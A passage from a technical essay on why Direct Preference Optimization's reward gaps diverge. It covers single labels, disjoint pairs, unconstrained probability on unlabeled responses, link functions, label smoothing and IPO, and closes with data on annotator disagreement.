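Whether the data are separable depends on the model as well as the labels. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a long and a short response, and annotators prefer the long one with probability 0.8. With one label per pair, about 800 labels favor the long response and 200 favor the short one. If the model has a single parameter, the reward for being long, the loss is the same as for one pair with 1,000 labels, and the optimum is about log(800/200) = 1.39, the true reward difference. If the model instead has a separate parameter for every pair, all 1,000 gaps diverge, about 200 of them in the wrong direction. Both models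 are fit to the same labels, but they differ in how many labels bear on each quantity they can adjust independently.

Large language models have enough capacity to behave like the second model. Fisch and colleagues point out that a policy can have billions of parameters, far more than there are preference pairs. In the linear case, if the feature differences are linearly independent, any set of labels, even a random one, has some θ that fits it. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that when a linear classifier has more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions label the training data correctly, but only some of them generalize well. So a model that can treat each pair separately may still learn a general rule, such as a preference for longer answers. But in the example the general rule gets 200 of the 1,000 labels wrong, and a flexible model can lower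 its loss further by memorizing those 200.

Some datasets remain inseparable however large the model is. If the labels on three pairs form a cycle, no model can rank all three as labeled, because each response has one implicit reward, so the reward gaps around the cycle add up to zero and cannot all be positive. A pair with conflicting labels also makes a dataset inseparable.

The scaling argument also extends beyond the last layer. If a policy π ranks every labeled pair correctly by its implicit rewards, we can raise each ratio π/π_ref to the power c, multiply by π_ref and normalize. The resulting policy's reward gaps are all c times as large. A real network may not represent these policies exactly, but if it can approximate them for ever larger c, it can keep lowering the loss.

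### How fast the gap grows

The logarithmic growth of the gap under plain gradient descent follows from the gradient, σ(−z). For one pair with p-hat = 1, a learning rate of 1 and time t measured in steps,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad z + e^{z} = t + 1$$

when z starts at zero. For large t, z is close to log t. The gap passes 1.39 after about 4 steps, 4.6 after about 100, and 10 after about 22,000. Reaching 20 takes roughly 485 million.

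If gradient descent acts on the log-ratio difference h instead of on z, β enters both the gradient and the conversion z = βh. The time needed is then proportional to 1/β², so lowering β from 1 to 0.1 makes the gap grow 100 times more slowly. The policy may still move further, because a given gap requires ten times the change in log-ratio.

With many shared parameters, the weights grow in a similar way. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that under logistic loss, the length of the weight vector goes to infinity while its direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given length. This growth doesn't change the labels an ordinary classifier predicts, because they depend only on the direction. In DPO, the length also determines how far the policy moves from the reference, which the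 KL penalty was meant to limit.

According to the same paper, Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, can lead to a different direction than plain gradient descent. Adam also divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking gradients slow it much less. The logarithmic rate therefore doesn't describe the bandit runs of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who used Adam.

### One label among a thousand

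Training can diverge because one pair has few labels, even when the dataset as a whole has plenty. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with three responses, treated as the arms of a bandit. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the Bradley–Terry model generates the labels. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times and arm 1 with arm 3 only once.

Arm 1 wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with arm 2, and the estimated gap between them usually falls within 0.15 of the true value. The remaining label compares arms 1 and 3, and it favors arm 3 with probability 0.27. Either way, arm 3 has only a win or only a loss, so Ford's condition fails and the estimated gap between arms 1 and 3 is infinite. When arm 3 wins, its estimated reward is infinitely higher than arm 1's, and a policy trained on these rewards converges to arm 3, whose true reward is zero.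 The 1,000 other labels cannot prevent this, because none of them involves arm 3.

Zhu and colleagues give two theorems that seem to conflict. By the consistency theorem, if the number of arms and the sampling frequency of each pair stay fixed, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones as the number of labels n grows, so overfitting disappears with unlimited data. By the finite-sample theorem, for every n above 500 there is a three-arm problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted rewards have an arbitrarily large excess loss on new comparisons.

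The theorems are compatible because the second one allows the sampling frequencies to change with n. Its proof has the pair of arms 1 and 3 come up with probability 1/n, so the dataset contains about one such comparison however large n is. The chance of exactly one is

$$\Big(1 - \frac1n\Big)^{n-1} \ge 0.36,$$

and the chance that its label favors arm 3 is more than 0.26. The product is about 0.09.

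That bound is conservative, because the expected loss on new data is also infinite when the single label correctly favors arm 1. The fit then assigns zero probability to a win by arm 3, which happens in 27% of new comparisons. So the probability of an arbitrarily large excess loss is at least 0.36. The chance of a serious ranking error also rises with the number of rarely compared arms. If ten arms with reward 0 are each compared with arm 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is about 96%.

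These theorems show that unlimited data can cure the failure, contrary to one argument for the Bradley–Terry explanation. The cure requires that p\* lie strictly between 0 and 1, rather than equal 1 exactly, and that the extra labels go to the same responses. But a developer who doubles the size of a typical preference dataset adds new prompts with new responses, each compared once. The number of rewards to estimate then grows as fast as the number of labels, so the consistency theorem does not apply. Zhu and colleagues say their construction imitates this regime, in which the number of samples is comparable to the number of dimensions.

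They blame the loss as well as the data, giving the root cause as the "inadequacy of the cross-entropy loss for long-tailed preference datasets". In their conclusion, they attribute the problem to the variance of human preference data and say that bias may contribute. Cross-entropy is the logistic loss that DPO uses, and a loss with a finite target would not diverge on the same labels. But Bradley–Terry is true here by construction, as it was for the 1,000 equally good responses, so a mismatch between the model and people's preferences cannot explain why the fit diverges.

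### Disjoint pairs

Fisch and colleagues prove a result for DPO itself under conditions closer to typical preference data. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair, that each pair has one preferred and one rejected response, and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. They show in Proposition 1 that, for any β above zero, at every global minimum of the DPO loss, the preferred response's odds against the rejected one, relative to the reference policy, are infinite for every pair.

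Because the pairs share no responses, each gap can change without affecting the others. The total loss is a sum of terms −log σ(z), one for each pair, and each term approaches its lower bound of zero only as its gap goes to infinity. The total therefore approaches its lower bound only as all the gaps go to infinity.

Fisch and colleagues introduce this result by crediting the diagnosis of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They identify the root issue as a pair with p\* = 1, then offer the disjoint pairs as a broader illustration. But the proposition depends only on the pattern of labels and a loss that keeps falling as the gap grows. Its assumptions and proof never mention p\*, so it holds whether the true preference probabilities are 1, meaning every annotator agrees, or 0.8 or 0.5. Fisch and colleagues later say that the issue could count as a classic case of overfitting.

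Ramesh and colleagues combine the same explanations in an appendix. They first note that a finite dataset commonly has one comparison per prompt, which may lead to the wrong inference that p\* = 1. They then use the Bradley–Terry model to turn that probability into an infinite reward difference. Both steps are correct for DPO. The first step, which extra labels can correct, explains why the estimated preference is extreme even when the true one is moderate. A separate question, about the loss, is whether the second step needs the Bradley–Terry link or would work with almost any other link function.

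### Whether a separate reward model helps

If single labels cause the divergence, a reward model trained on those labels should have the same problem. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) say that it does in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*. A binary label sets the target preference probability to 1 even when the preferred response is only marginally better. They write that the resulting problem, which earlier work analyzed for DPO, "applies to reward modeling as well". The three-arm example of Zhu and colleagues is also about reward models.

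This conflicts with the claim by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that an underfitted reward model protects RLHF, and with a remark in Ramesh and colleagues' survey of related work that avoiding a separate reward model "reduces reward overfitting". Kim and colleagues are right mathematically, because a reward model and DPO minimize the same loss on the same labels. Any protection must come from how developers train reward models and what happens to the rewards afterward.

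Fisch and colleagues argue that a reward model protects against DPO's degenerate solutions because it outputs real numbers, which always imply preference probabilities above zero. This is true of any trained reward model, but it is also true of a DPO policy after any finite number of steps, since a softmax over finite scores never assigns a probability of exactly zero. They are therefore comparing a trained reward model with DPO's theoretical optimum. Their better argument is that developers can regularize a reward model directly, and they cite earlier work that found explicit reward models more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards on new data.

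Zhu and colleagues found that reward models overfit even when Bradley–Terry is true. They took responses from a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness and used an existing 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They applied the Bradley–Terry formula to its scores to generate new labels, then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on them. Loss on held-out data began to rise after one or two passes through the training set. A mismatch between the formula and real annotators can't explain this, because the formula generated the labels. Memorizing noisy labels would produce such a rise, but the team plotted losses and accuracies rather than reward gaps, so it did not observe divergence directly. Accuracy hardly fell on a second dataset, which contained comparisons of summaries.

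The team also trained policies against these reward models, using the checkpoint of each with the lowest held-out loss. The ground-truth reward still declined after a few thousand steps. Stopping the reward model at its best point therefore did not prevent the decline when the KL penalty was weak. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, so the experiment is not a fair test of whether strong KL regularization can make up for a flawed reward model.

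Zhu and colleagues report from earlier work on RLHF that developers generally train reward models for just one pass, because the held-out loss can rise afterward. They prove a result that helps explain why stopping early works. If all the rewards start equal, one step of gradient descent makes each reward proportional to the response's wins minus its losses. In the three-arm example, suppose the single label wrongly favors arm 3. Arm 1 has about 461 more wins than losses and arm 3 has one more, so arm 1 ranks first by a wide margin. With a learning rate of 1 on the average loss, the gap between arms 1 and 2 settles within about ten steps, but arm 3 needs about 600 to overtake arm 1. A developer who stops in between gets nearly correct rewards for the well-labeled arms and a small error on arm 3.

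A typical preference dataset has no such window. Each response has exactly one win or one loss, so if every response has its own parameter, the first step moves all the gaps by the same amount, whether or not their labels match the majority preference. Stopping early keeps the gaps small, in a reward model or in DPO, but it can't separate the misleading labels from the sound ones. Only shared parameters can do that, because they allow the labels on similar pairs to outweigh a misleading one.

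## The case that preference data leave the policy undetermined

The first two explanations concern the reward gap between two labeled responses. A third explanation is that many policies fit the labels equally well, and some of them place nearly all their probability on text that nobody rated. This is possible because a language model can produce vastly more responses than annotators will ever compare, and a loss built from ratios within labeled pairs does not directly limit how probable the other responses become. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) use this to explain why models deteriorated under DPO, IPO and a third loss when KL regularization was weak.

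### What the losses leave free

The argument treats a policy as a long list of numbers. Let the vector u have one entry for every possible response to every prompt, namely the log of the response's probability under the policy over its probability under the reference. Write each comparison i as a vector $q_i$ with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The product $q_i^\top u$ is then the log-ratio difference h for that pair, and the total loss is

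$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^\top u\big).$$

For DPO, g(z) is −log σ(z). For IPO, it is the squared distance from the target gap. For SLiC, it is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the gap reaches 1.

The vectors $q_i$ form the rows of a matrix Q. The loss depends on the policy only through Qu, so adding any vector v with Qv = 0 to u leaves every gap and the loss unchanged. These vectors form the null space of Q. The matrix has one row per comparison but one column per possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens. The rank of Q cannot exceed its number of rows, and this rank deficiency means the data constrain almost none of the directions in which the policy could move.

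The response probabilities for each prompt must still sum to one, but that is only one constraint per prompt, and any probability the labeled responses lose can move to any unlabeled response.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many minimizers of the DPO loss put weight on responses outside the data if some direction in the null space changes only responses in the data and every prompt has at least one response outside it. Every dataset of preference pairs satisfies the first condition, because shifting the log-probabilities of all the labeled responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call it the harder condition and say that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. Conflicting labels do matter, but because the proof starts from a policy that minimizes the loss, and DPO has no minimizer with a finite gap when all the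 labels on an isolated pair agree.

### Two opposite labels on one pair

Their example has one prompt and three responses. One label prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and $y_3$ is never compared. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is zero, which with a uniform reference policy only requires them to be equally likely. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) both reach the minimum, as does the reference. Rafailov and colleagues also list (0, 0, 1), which is the limit as the first two probabilities stay equal and approach zero. The gap stays finite in this example, and the set of minimizers is the same for every β.

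IPO has the same minimizers. The two labels contribute

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(-h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = 2h^2 + \frac{1}{2\beta^2},$$

which is lowest at h = 0 for every β. The hinge loss leaves even more freedom, since any gap between −1 and 1 minimizes it.

Yet Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list this same dataset for an experiment meant to distinguish DPO from IPO. They introduce it by claiming that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero, whatever β is. They report that DPO completely ignored the reference policy, while IPO lowered the third response's probability only gradually, depending on β.

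The printed data cannot produce that difference. The two losses have the same minimizers, and they also treat the third response the same way during training. The policy has one adjustable score per response, and the third response's score affects neither loss, so its gradient is always zero. A run that starts at the uniform reference stays there, apart from small movements caused by random batches of labels.

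Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues print the same two labels in their November 2023 preprint and in the 2024 conference version. The later version multiplies the IPO loss by β and adds the four-response table, but neither change affects the minimizers here.

One more label in the dataset, preferring $y_2$ to $y_3$, could explain the discrepancy. With that label, DPO would push the probability of $y_3$ to zero at every β, while IPO would give it a probability of 31% at β = 5, 23% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1, much as the team describes. This is a guess. It fits their statement that the pair of $y_1$ and $y_3$ is unobserved, but conflicts with their statement that the dataset has two preferences. If the guess is right, the experiment concerned a response that lost its only comparison, so it provides no evidence that IPO controls responses without labels.

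An appendix to the same paper shows that IPO doesn't control the probabilities of responses missing from the comparisons. In its example, the reference policy is uniform over three responses, but the comparisons involve only the first two. Any policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two minimizes the IPO loss. If p\* = 1 and β = 1, the ratio is about 1.65, so (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.0062, 0.0038, 0.99) both minimize it. The proof that IPO has a single minimum assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce, which is impossible for text.

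### One preference in a tree of sequences

A loss can have bad minimizers that training never reaches. Rafailov and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to track every sequence, to find out where training moves the probability. The policy chooses among three actions three times in a row, which gives a tree of 27 sequences. They first trained a recurrent neural network to imitate three of the sequences, then trained it on a single comparison between two of those three, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

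All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to a few sequences outside the comparison, and the compared sequences could lose much of theirs. The pattern was similar across values of β, but the runs were noisy, and in one DPO run the preferred sequence kept a large share. The team attributes the noise to the loss having many solutions.

The IPO and hinge results are more informative because both losses stop widening the gap at a finite size, so an infinite optimum cannot explain them. The freedom in the loss doesn't fully explain them either. If every sequence had its own score, gradient descent on one comparison would raise the preferred sequence's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred sequence could only gain probability. In a recurrent network, all the sequences share weights, so an update based on two of them also changes the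 rest. Many outcomes are therefore consistent with the data, and the network and optimizer determine which one occurs.

### How preferred responses lose probability

Fisch and colleagues show that DPO permits extreme outcomes. Their Corollary 1 again considers disjoint pairs with a separate parameter for every response, and assumes that the reference policy gives each response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy is then a global minimizer of the DPO loss exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero. The gap can be infinite only if the rejected response's probability is zero, because the preferred response's probability cannot exceed 1. But the preferred response's probability can be as small as one in a billion, with the remaining probability on text outside the dataset.

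Two effects combine to produce this result. Divergence eliminates the rejected responses, and because nothing constrains absolute probabilities, the preferred ones can nearly disappear too. IPO avoids only the first effect. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by about 148, but both probabilities can still be tiny.

Fisch and colleagues also analyze a bag-of-words model, which gives every token a score θ and ignores word order. For a response of n tokens with token counts c(y),

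$$\log \pi_\theta(y) = c(y)\cdot\theta - n \log \sum_j e^{\theta_j}.$$

For a labeled pair of responses of equal length, the DPO gradient is proportional to $c(y_w) - c(y_l)$, where $c(y)$ is the vector of token counts in $y$. Counts of tokens that occur equally often in both responses cancel, so training raises the scores only of tokens that are more frequent in the preferred response. If all scores start equal, the sequence that gains most repeats the token whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the other.

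For example, take a vocabulary of four words, a uniform reference policy and annotators who prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". Training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount. The table gives the probabilities before training and at three finite optima.

| Point in training | h | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
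| DPO optimum, p-hat = 0.8, β = 1 | 1.39 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| IPO optimum, one label, β = 0.1 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.003% | 62% |
| DPO optimum, p-hat = 0.8, β = 0.1 | 13.9 | 0.0001% | nearly 0 | 99.4% |

With weak regularization, both methods end up mostly producing "cat cat cat", even though no gap is infinite. The outcome depends on the training path as well as the data. Scores of 2.5 for "the", "cat" and "sat" and −2.5 for "dog" would also give h = 5, and therefore the same loss, but "the cat sat" would have a probability of 3.7%, about nine times as high. Gradient descent does not reach this solution because it never changes the scores of the shared words.

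Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls at every step, although they describe the probability itself as plummeting. In the example, the probability first rises from 1.6% to 2.2%. They add that the probability falls faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping training early enough for pairs that differ by a word therefore leaves more distinct pairs undertrained.

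A falling probability is not always a bad sign. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble samples from it. Averaged over such samples, the log-ratio equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

which is zero at the start and negative for every other policy. Some decline is therefore the price of changing the model at all. In the summarization runs of Rafailov and colleagues, quality improved at first as this average fell, and worsened only past a certain point.

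*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss can fall while the model still favors the rejected response. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response nine times as likely as the preferred one. At β = 1, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.11 by the time the two are equally likely, so most of the decrease happens while the model still favors the rejected response. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Shi and colleagues that DPO prioritizes statistically distinguishable behavior over behavior that matches people's values. The bag-of-words model behaves similarly when it concentrates on "cat".

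Yang and colleagues go further and argue that a weakening gradient can trap training in the wrong order. In this example the factor σ(−z) drops from 0.5 to 0.1, which slows training but doesn't stop it. They also conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the RLHF optimum favors the rejected response. But the two optima are identical for an isolated pair with a finite true reward difference and unlimited labels. If p\* = 0.8 and β = 1, both methods multiply the odds of the preferred response by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, and the rejected response remains more likely.

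### Freedom without divergence, and divergence without freedom

An undetermined policy is a separate problem from a diverging reward gap, as two small cases show. If a pair of responses has two opposite labels and the prompt has a third possible response, the pair's reward gap is finite, but the third response can have any probability. If a prompt has only two possible responses, their probabilities sum to one, so their ratio determines the whole policy, but DPO still diverges when the pair has one label.

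The policy's being undetermined by preference data can't explain why raising β constrains IPO but not DPO, because the null space of Q is the same for both methods and does not depend on β. It also needs a different remedy. Repeated labels on a pair give DPO a finite optimum once annotators disagree, but they don't determine the probability of responses outside the pair.

DPO and IPO share a weakness, which is that preference data can leave the policy undetermined. Both methods derive from an objective with a KL penalty that covers every response, and this objective has exactly one optimum for any finite reward function. On a limited dataset, though, their training losses enforce only the part of that optimum that concerns labeled pairs. RLHF has a related problem, since preference labels do not determine a reward model's scores on unseen text, but its KL penalty still limits how far a wrong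 score can move the policy. Pessimistic variants of DPO add an explicit penalty for a similar purpose.

The two problems can also compound, because shared parameters determine where the displaced probability goes and the diverging gap in DPO removes the limit on how much of it moves. In the bag-of-words example, the share of "cat cat cat" depends on h. IPO at β = 1 targets h = 0.5, which gives that response only about 3%. With one label, DPO puts no limit on h, so the share approaches 100% at every β.

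## Which change removes the divergence

IPO differs from DPO in more than one way, so we can't tell from the comparison by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues which difference stops the reward gap from growing. We can change one ingredient at a time on an isolated pair. DPO combines a single label, here favoring the first response, with a logistic link and the log loss, −log σ(z). The next table gives the gap z that minimizes the loss when these ingredients change. We calculated each gap directly from the derivative of the loss.

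| Change from DPO | Loss on the pair | Optimal gap z |
|---|---|---|
| None | −log σ(z) | infinite |
| Normal link | −log Φ(z) | infinite |
| Link from uniform noise | −log F(z), where F(z) = (1 + z)/2 up to z = 1, then 1 | any gap of 1 or more |
| Logistic link with a 10% error rate built in | −log(0.1 + 0.8σ(z)) | infinite |
| Squared error on the probability | (1 − σ(z))² | infinite |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −0.9 log σ(z) − 0.1 log σ(−z) | 2.20 |
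| Ridge penalty, λ = 0.1 | −log σ(z) + 0.05z² | 1.63 |
| Soft label of 0.8 that rescales the gap | −log σ(0.6z) | infinite |
| IPO | (z − 0.5)²/β² | 0.5 |
| Unlimited labels, p\* = 0.8 | −0.8 log σ(z) − 0.2 log σ(−z) | 1.39 |
| Unlimited labels, p\* = 1 | −log σ(z) | infinite |

Wherever z is finite, raising β again keeps the policy closer to the reference.

### Other link functions

Each link function corresponds to an assumption about noise. Suppose an annotator prefers the first response whenever its reward advantage z exceeds random noise. The preference probability is then F(z), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. Logistic noise gives the Bradley–Terry model, and normal noise gives the probit model, which *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) attributes to Louis Thurstone's 1927 work and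 calls the first preference model in the literature.

Switching to the normal link drops Bradley–Terry but keeps maximum likelihood and the single label. The loss is −log Φ(z), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and its slope is −φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the normal density. The slope is negative at every gap, so the gap still diverges. Under plain gradient descent, it grows roughly as √(2 log t) after t steps, more slowly than the log t growth with the logistic link. With a learning rate of 1, the gap takes about 140,000 steps to reach 5, compared with about 150 for the logistic link.

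Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives the slope for any link whose noise has a positive density f at every value. In terms of the log-ratio difference h, it is

$$-\beta\,\frac{f(\beta h)}{F(\beta h)}.$$

Kruzhilov uses this formula to study how β affects the size of training updates. Since f is never zero, the formula also implies divergence for the whole class, including Laplace noise and many Student-t distributions.

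Bounded noise is the exception. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, a reward advantage of 1 makes the preference certain, so the link is a straight line that reaches 1 at z = 1 and stays there. With one label, the loss and its gradient fall to zero at that point, and training stops widening the gap. The linear link also appears in the 2024 paper's list of published preference models. On single labels, then, the gap diverges if the link keeps rising at every finite gap, but it does not diverge under every likelihood objective.

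A link function can keep rising without approaching 1. Suppose a developer knows that 10% of labels are wrong and models the probability of the observed label as 0.1 + 0.8σ(z). This probability never exceeds 0.9 but always rises with z, so the gap diverges even though the developer has modeled the errors correctly.

The exception for bounded noise supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' claim that an unbounded Ψ causes the divergence. Their function Ψ turns a preference probability q into a score, as the inverse of a link function does. For uniform noise, that inverse is 2q − 1, which is bounded and is IPO's identity function stretched and shifted. For the logistic and normal links, the inverse goes to infinity as q approaches 1. Their narrower claim that Bradley–Terry causes the divergence fails because Bradley–Terry uses the logistic link, and the normal link has the same problem.

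A bounded link limits how far the policy moves but doesn't improve the estimated preference. At z = 1, the model predicts that every annotator will prefer the first response, which is as wrong for a pair with p\* = 0.8 as DPO's prediction at an infinite gap. The loss is also infinite if a later label favors the other response, because the model gave that label a probability of zero.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes learning the link function from data, but this does not add the missing information either. When every label agrees with some ranking, a non-decreasing link can rise to 1 at the smallest reward gap among the labeled pairs. The rewards then stay finite, but the model still assigns probability 1 to every training label.

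### Squared error in place of log loss

Another possibility is to keep the logistic link and replace the log loss by squared error on the predicted probability, (1 − σ(z))². This is not a likelihood, and it never exceeds 1. Its slope is

$$-2\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)^2,$$

which is negative everywhere, so the gap still diverges, at about half the logarithmic rate of DPO.

Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper scoring rules, so the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency. With one label, that frequency is 1. A logistic function reaches 1 only as its input goes to infinity, so minimizing any strictly proper scoring rule makes that input diverge, not just maximum likelihood.

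IPO also uses a squared error, but with a different link. Its loss is proportional to

$$\big(z - \tfrac12\big)^2 = \big(1 - (\tfrac12 + z)\big)^2,$$

which is the squared error of a model that predicts a preference probability of ½ + z. Relative to DPO, IPO therefore changes both the link and the loss. Changing only the loss leaves the gap infinite, while changing only the link to a straight line that stops at 1 makes a finite gap optimal. The squared error then makes that gap unique, because IPO's line doesn't stop at 1, and overshooting the target raises the loss.

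### Bradley–Terry with a smoothed label or a penalty

Label smoothing keeps the link, the log loss and the single label. It trains as if each label were wrong with probability ε, by replacing the targets 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. The slope with respect to z is σ(z) − (1 − ε), and setting it to zero gives

$$z = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The result is 4.60 for ε = 0.01, 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. The last value equals the true reward difference for a pair with p\* = 0.8, but one label in five will give the result the wrong sign.

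Label smoothing and a built-in error rate both assume that some labels are wrong, but only smoothing removes the divergence. With a built-in error rate, training maximizes the probability of the observed label, and a larger gap always increases that probability. Smoothing doesn't describe the noise more accurately, but it changes the target probability to 1 − ε, which a finite gap produces.

A ridge penalty adds (λ/2)z² to the loss, which amounts to assuming, before seeing any labels, that large gaps are unlikely. The optimal z solves σ(−z) = λz, which gives 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01.

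A fixed ridge penalty on the summed loss has less influence as a pair gets more labels, so at p\* = 0.8 the gap approaches the correct value of 1.39. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the gap instead approaches 1.05, and adding labels does not correct it. When all the labels agree, the gap under ridge grows without limit as labels are added, while the gap under smoothing stays at 2.20.

### Getting IPO's solution from Bradley–Terry

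With one label, IPO's target is z = 0.5. Label-smoothed DPO has the same optimum when log((1 − ε)/ε) = 0.5, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.378.$$

So on isolated pairs with one label each, the two methods have the same optimal gap at every β. We can get IPO's solution on such data while keeping the Bradley–Terry model.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, get the same number by treating preference training as classification. They recover IPO by giving the preferred response a soft label of σ(½), about 0.622, and the rejected one 0.378, then minimizing the squared error between the predicted and target log-odds. In their view, IPO keeps the KL penalty from vanishing "merely because it employs soft classification labels", and ordinary cross-entropy with soft labels would also keep it from vanishing.

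This is right for label smoothing, but soft labels don't always remove the divergence. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) attributes DPO's over-optimization to the Bradley–Terry assumption and proposes a loss that uses soft labels differently. Kruzhilov gives this loss as −log σ((2p-hat − 1)z). With an accurate soft label of 0.8, it becomes −log σ(0.6z), which keeps falling as z grows. The soft label weakens the gradient, but the loss still has no minimum at a finite z, so the gap diverges.

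IPO and smoothed DPO produce nearly the same gaps even when pairs share responses. In the earlier example where a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, the gap between neighbors is 0.333 under IPO and 0.336 under smoothed DPO. If 80% of the labels on a pair favor one response, the gap is 0.300 under IPO and 0.296 under smoothed DPO. The results are close because the logistic function is almost a straight line for gaps this small.

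Training can still differ because the two losses have different slopes. At β = 0.1, the initial slope with respect to h is −10 for the unscaled IPO loss and about −0.012 for smoothed DPO, so the same learning rate would produce very different runs. The IPO slope also gets steeper as the gap moves further from its target, while the smoothed DPO slope is bounded.

An error rate of 38% is implausibly high for most datasets, so IPO's target is conservative. Rho (2025) points out in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that this uniform target exaggerates true reward differences below 0.5 (p\* below 0.622) and shrinks larger ones. At p\* = 0.8, the target is about a third of the true difference.

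### When the preference really is certain

Collecting more labels, as the single-label explanation suggests, does not help when p\* is truly 1. Smoothing works on such a pair by treating the certain preference as uncertain, and IPO works by setting a finite target.

A finite reward difference can also represent unanimity. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions and give each a weight. For each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that rank one response higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. If all the annotators prefer one summary to another, every function must rank it higher, but a tiny difference is enough. This approach separates how many people hold a preference from how strong it is. Bradley–Terry uses a single number for both, which is why the difference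 is infinite in the earlier example of the misspelled summary.

How much this matters depends on how common such pairs are. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets. In MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each), annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each), they disagreed on 24%. These figures leave out pairs on which the annotators expressed only ties or slight preferences.

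Annotators never disagree on a certain pair, one with p\* = 1, so at most about 61% of the MultiPref pairs and 76% of the HelpSteer2 pairs can be certain. The real shares could be much lower. Ignoring ties, four annotators would disagree on about 40% of pairs if every pair had p\* = 0.88.

Zhang and colleagues found that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, rather than mistakes. They also note that the original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, which makes its preferences look more uniform than they were.

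Agreement rates between two annotators are even weaker evidence about certainty. *TaP* (2025) had three doctoral students label 300 response pairs, and any two of them agreed on nearly 80%. That rate would fit if every pair had p\* of about 0.89, but also if 60% of pairs were certain and annotators were evenly split on the rest. Four labels per pair would hardly distinguish the two cases, since they would be unanimous on 62% of pairs in the first and 65% in the second. With ten labels, the figures would be 30% and 60%.

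Individual annotators are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but if people often reverse their own choices, then probably only a minority of response pairs in ordinary human data would get the same label from every annotator every time.

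Labels from AI models differ from human labels because a model that always gives the same answer makes every preference certain in its own labels, even though people may disagree with it. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared language-model judgments of grammar corrections with those of four human annotators. On pairs where the humans reached a consensus, a unanimous verdict from three model judgments matched it 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a split verdict.

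For such data, whether more labels help depends on whose preferences the developer wants to learn. More labels from the same model would leave p-hat at 1, while labels from people would often lower it. If the developer wants the policy to follow a deterministic judge, only a change to the objective can keep the gap finite.

### Measuring Bradley–Terry misfit separately

Because Bradley–Terry fits almost any single pair, Wills and colleagues measure its misfit on sets of three responses. Let f\*(y, y′) be the log-odds that annotators prefer y to y′. The curl of three responses is

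$$f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1).$$

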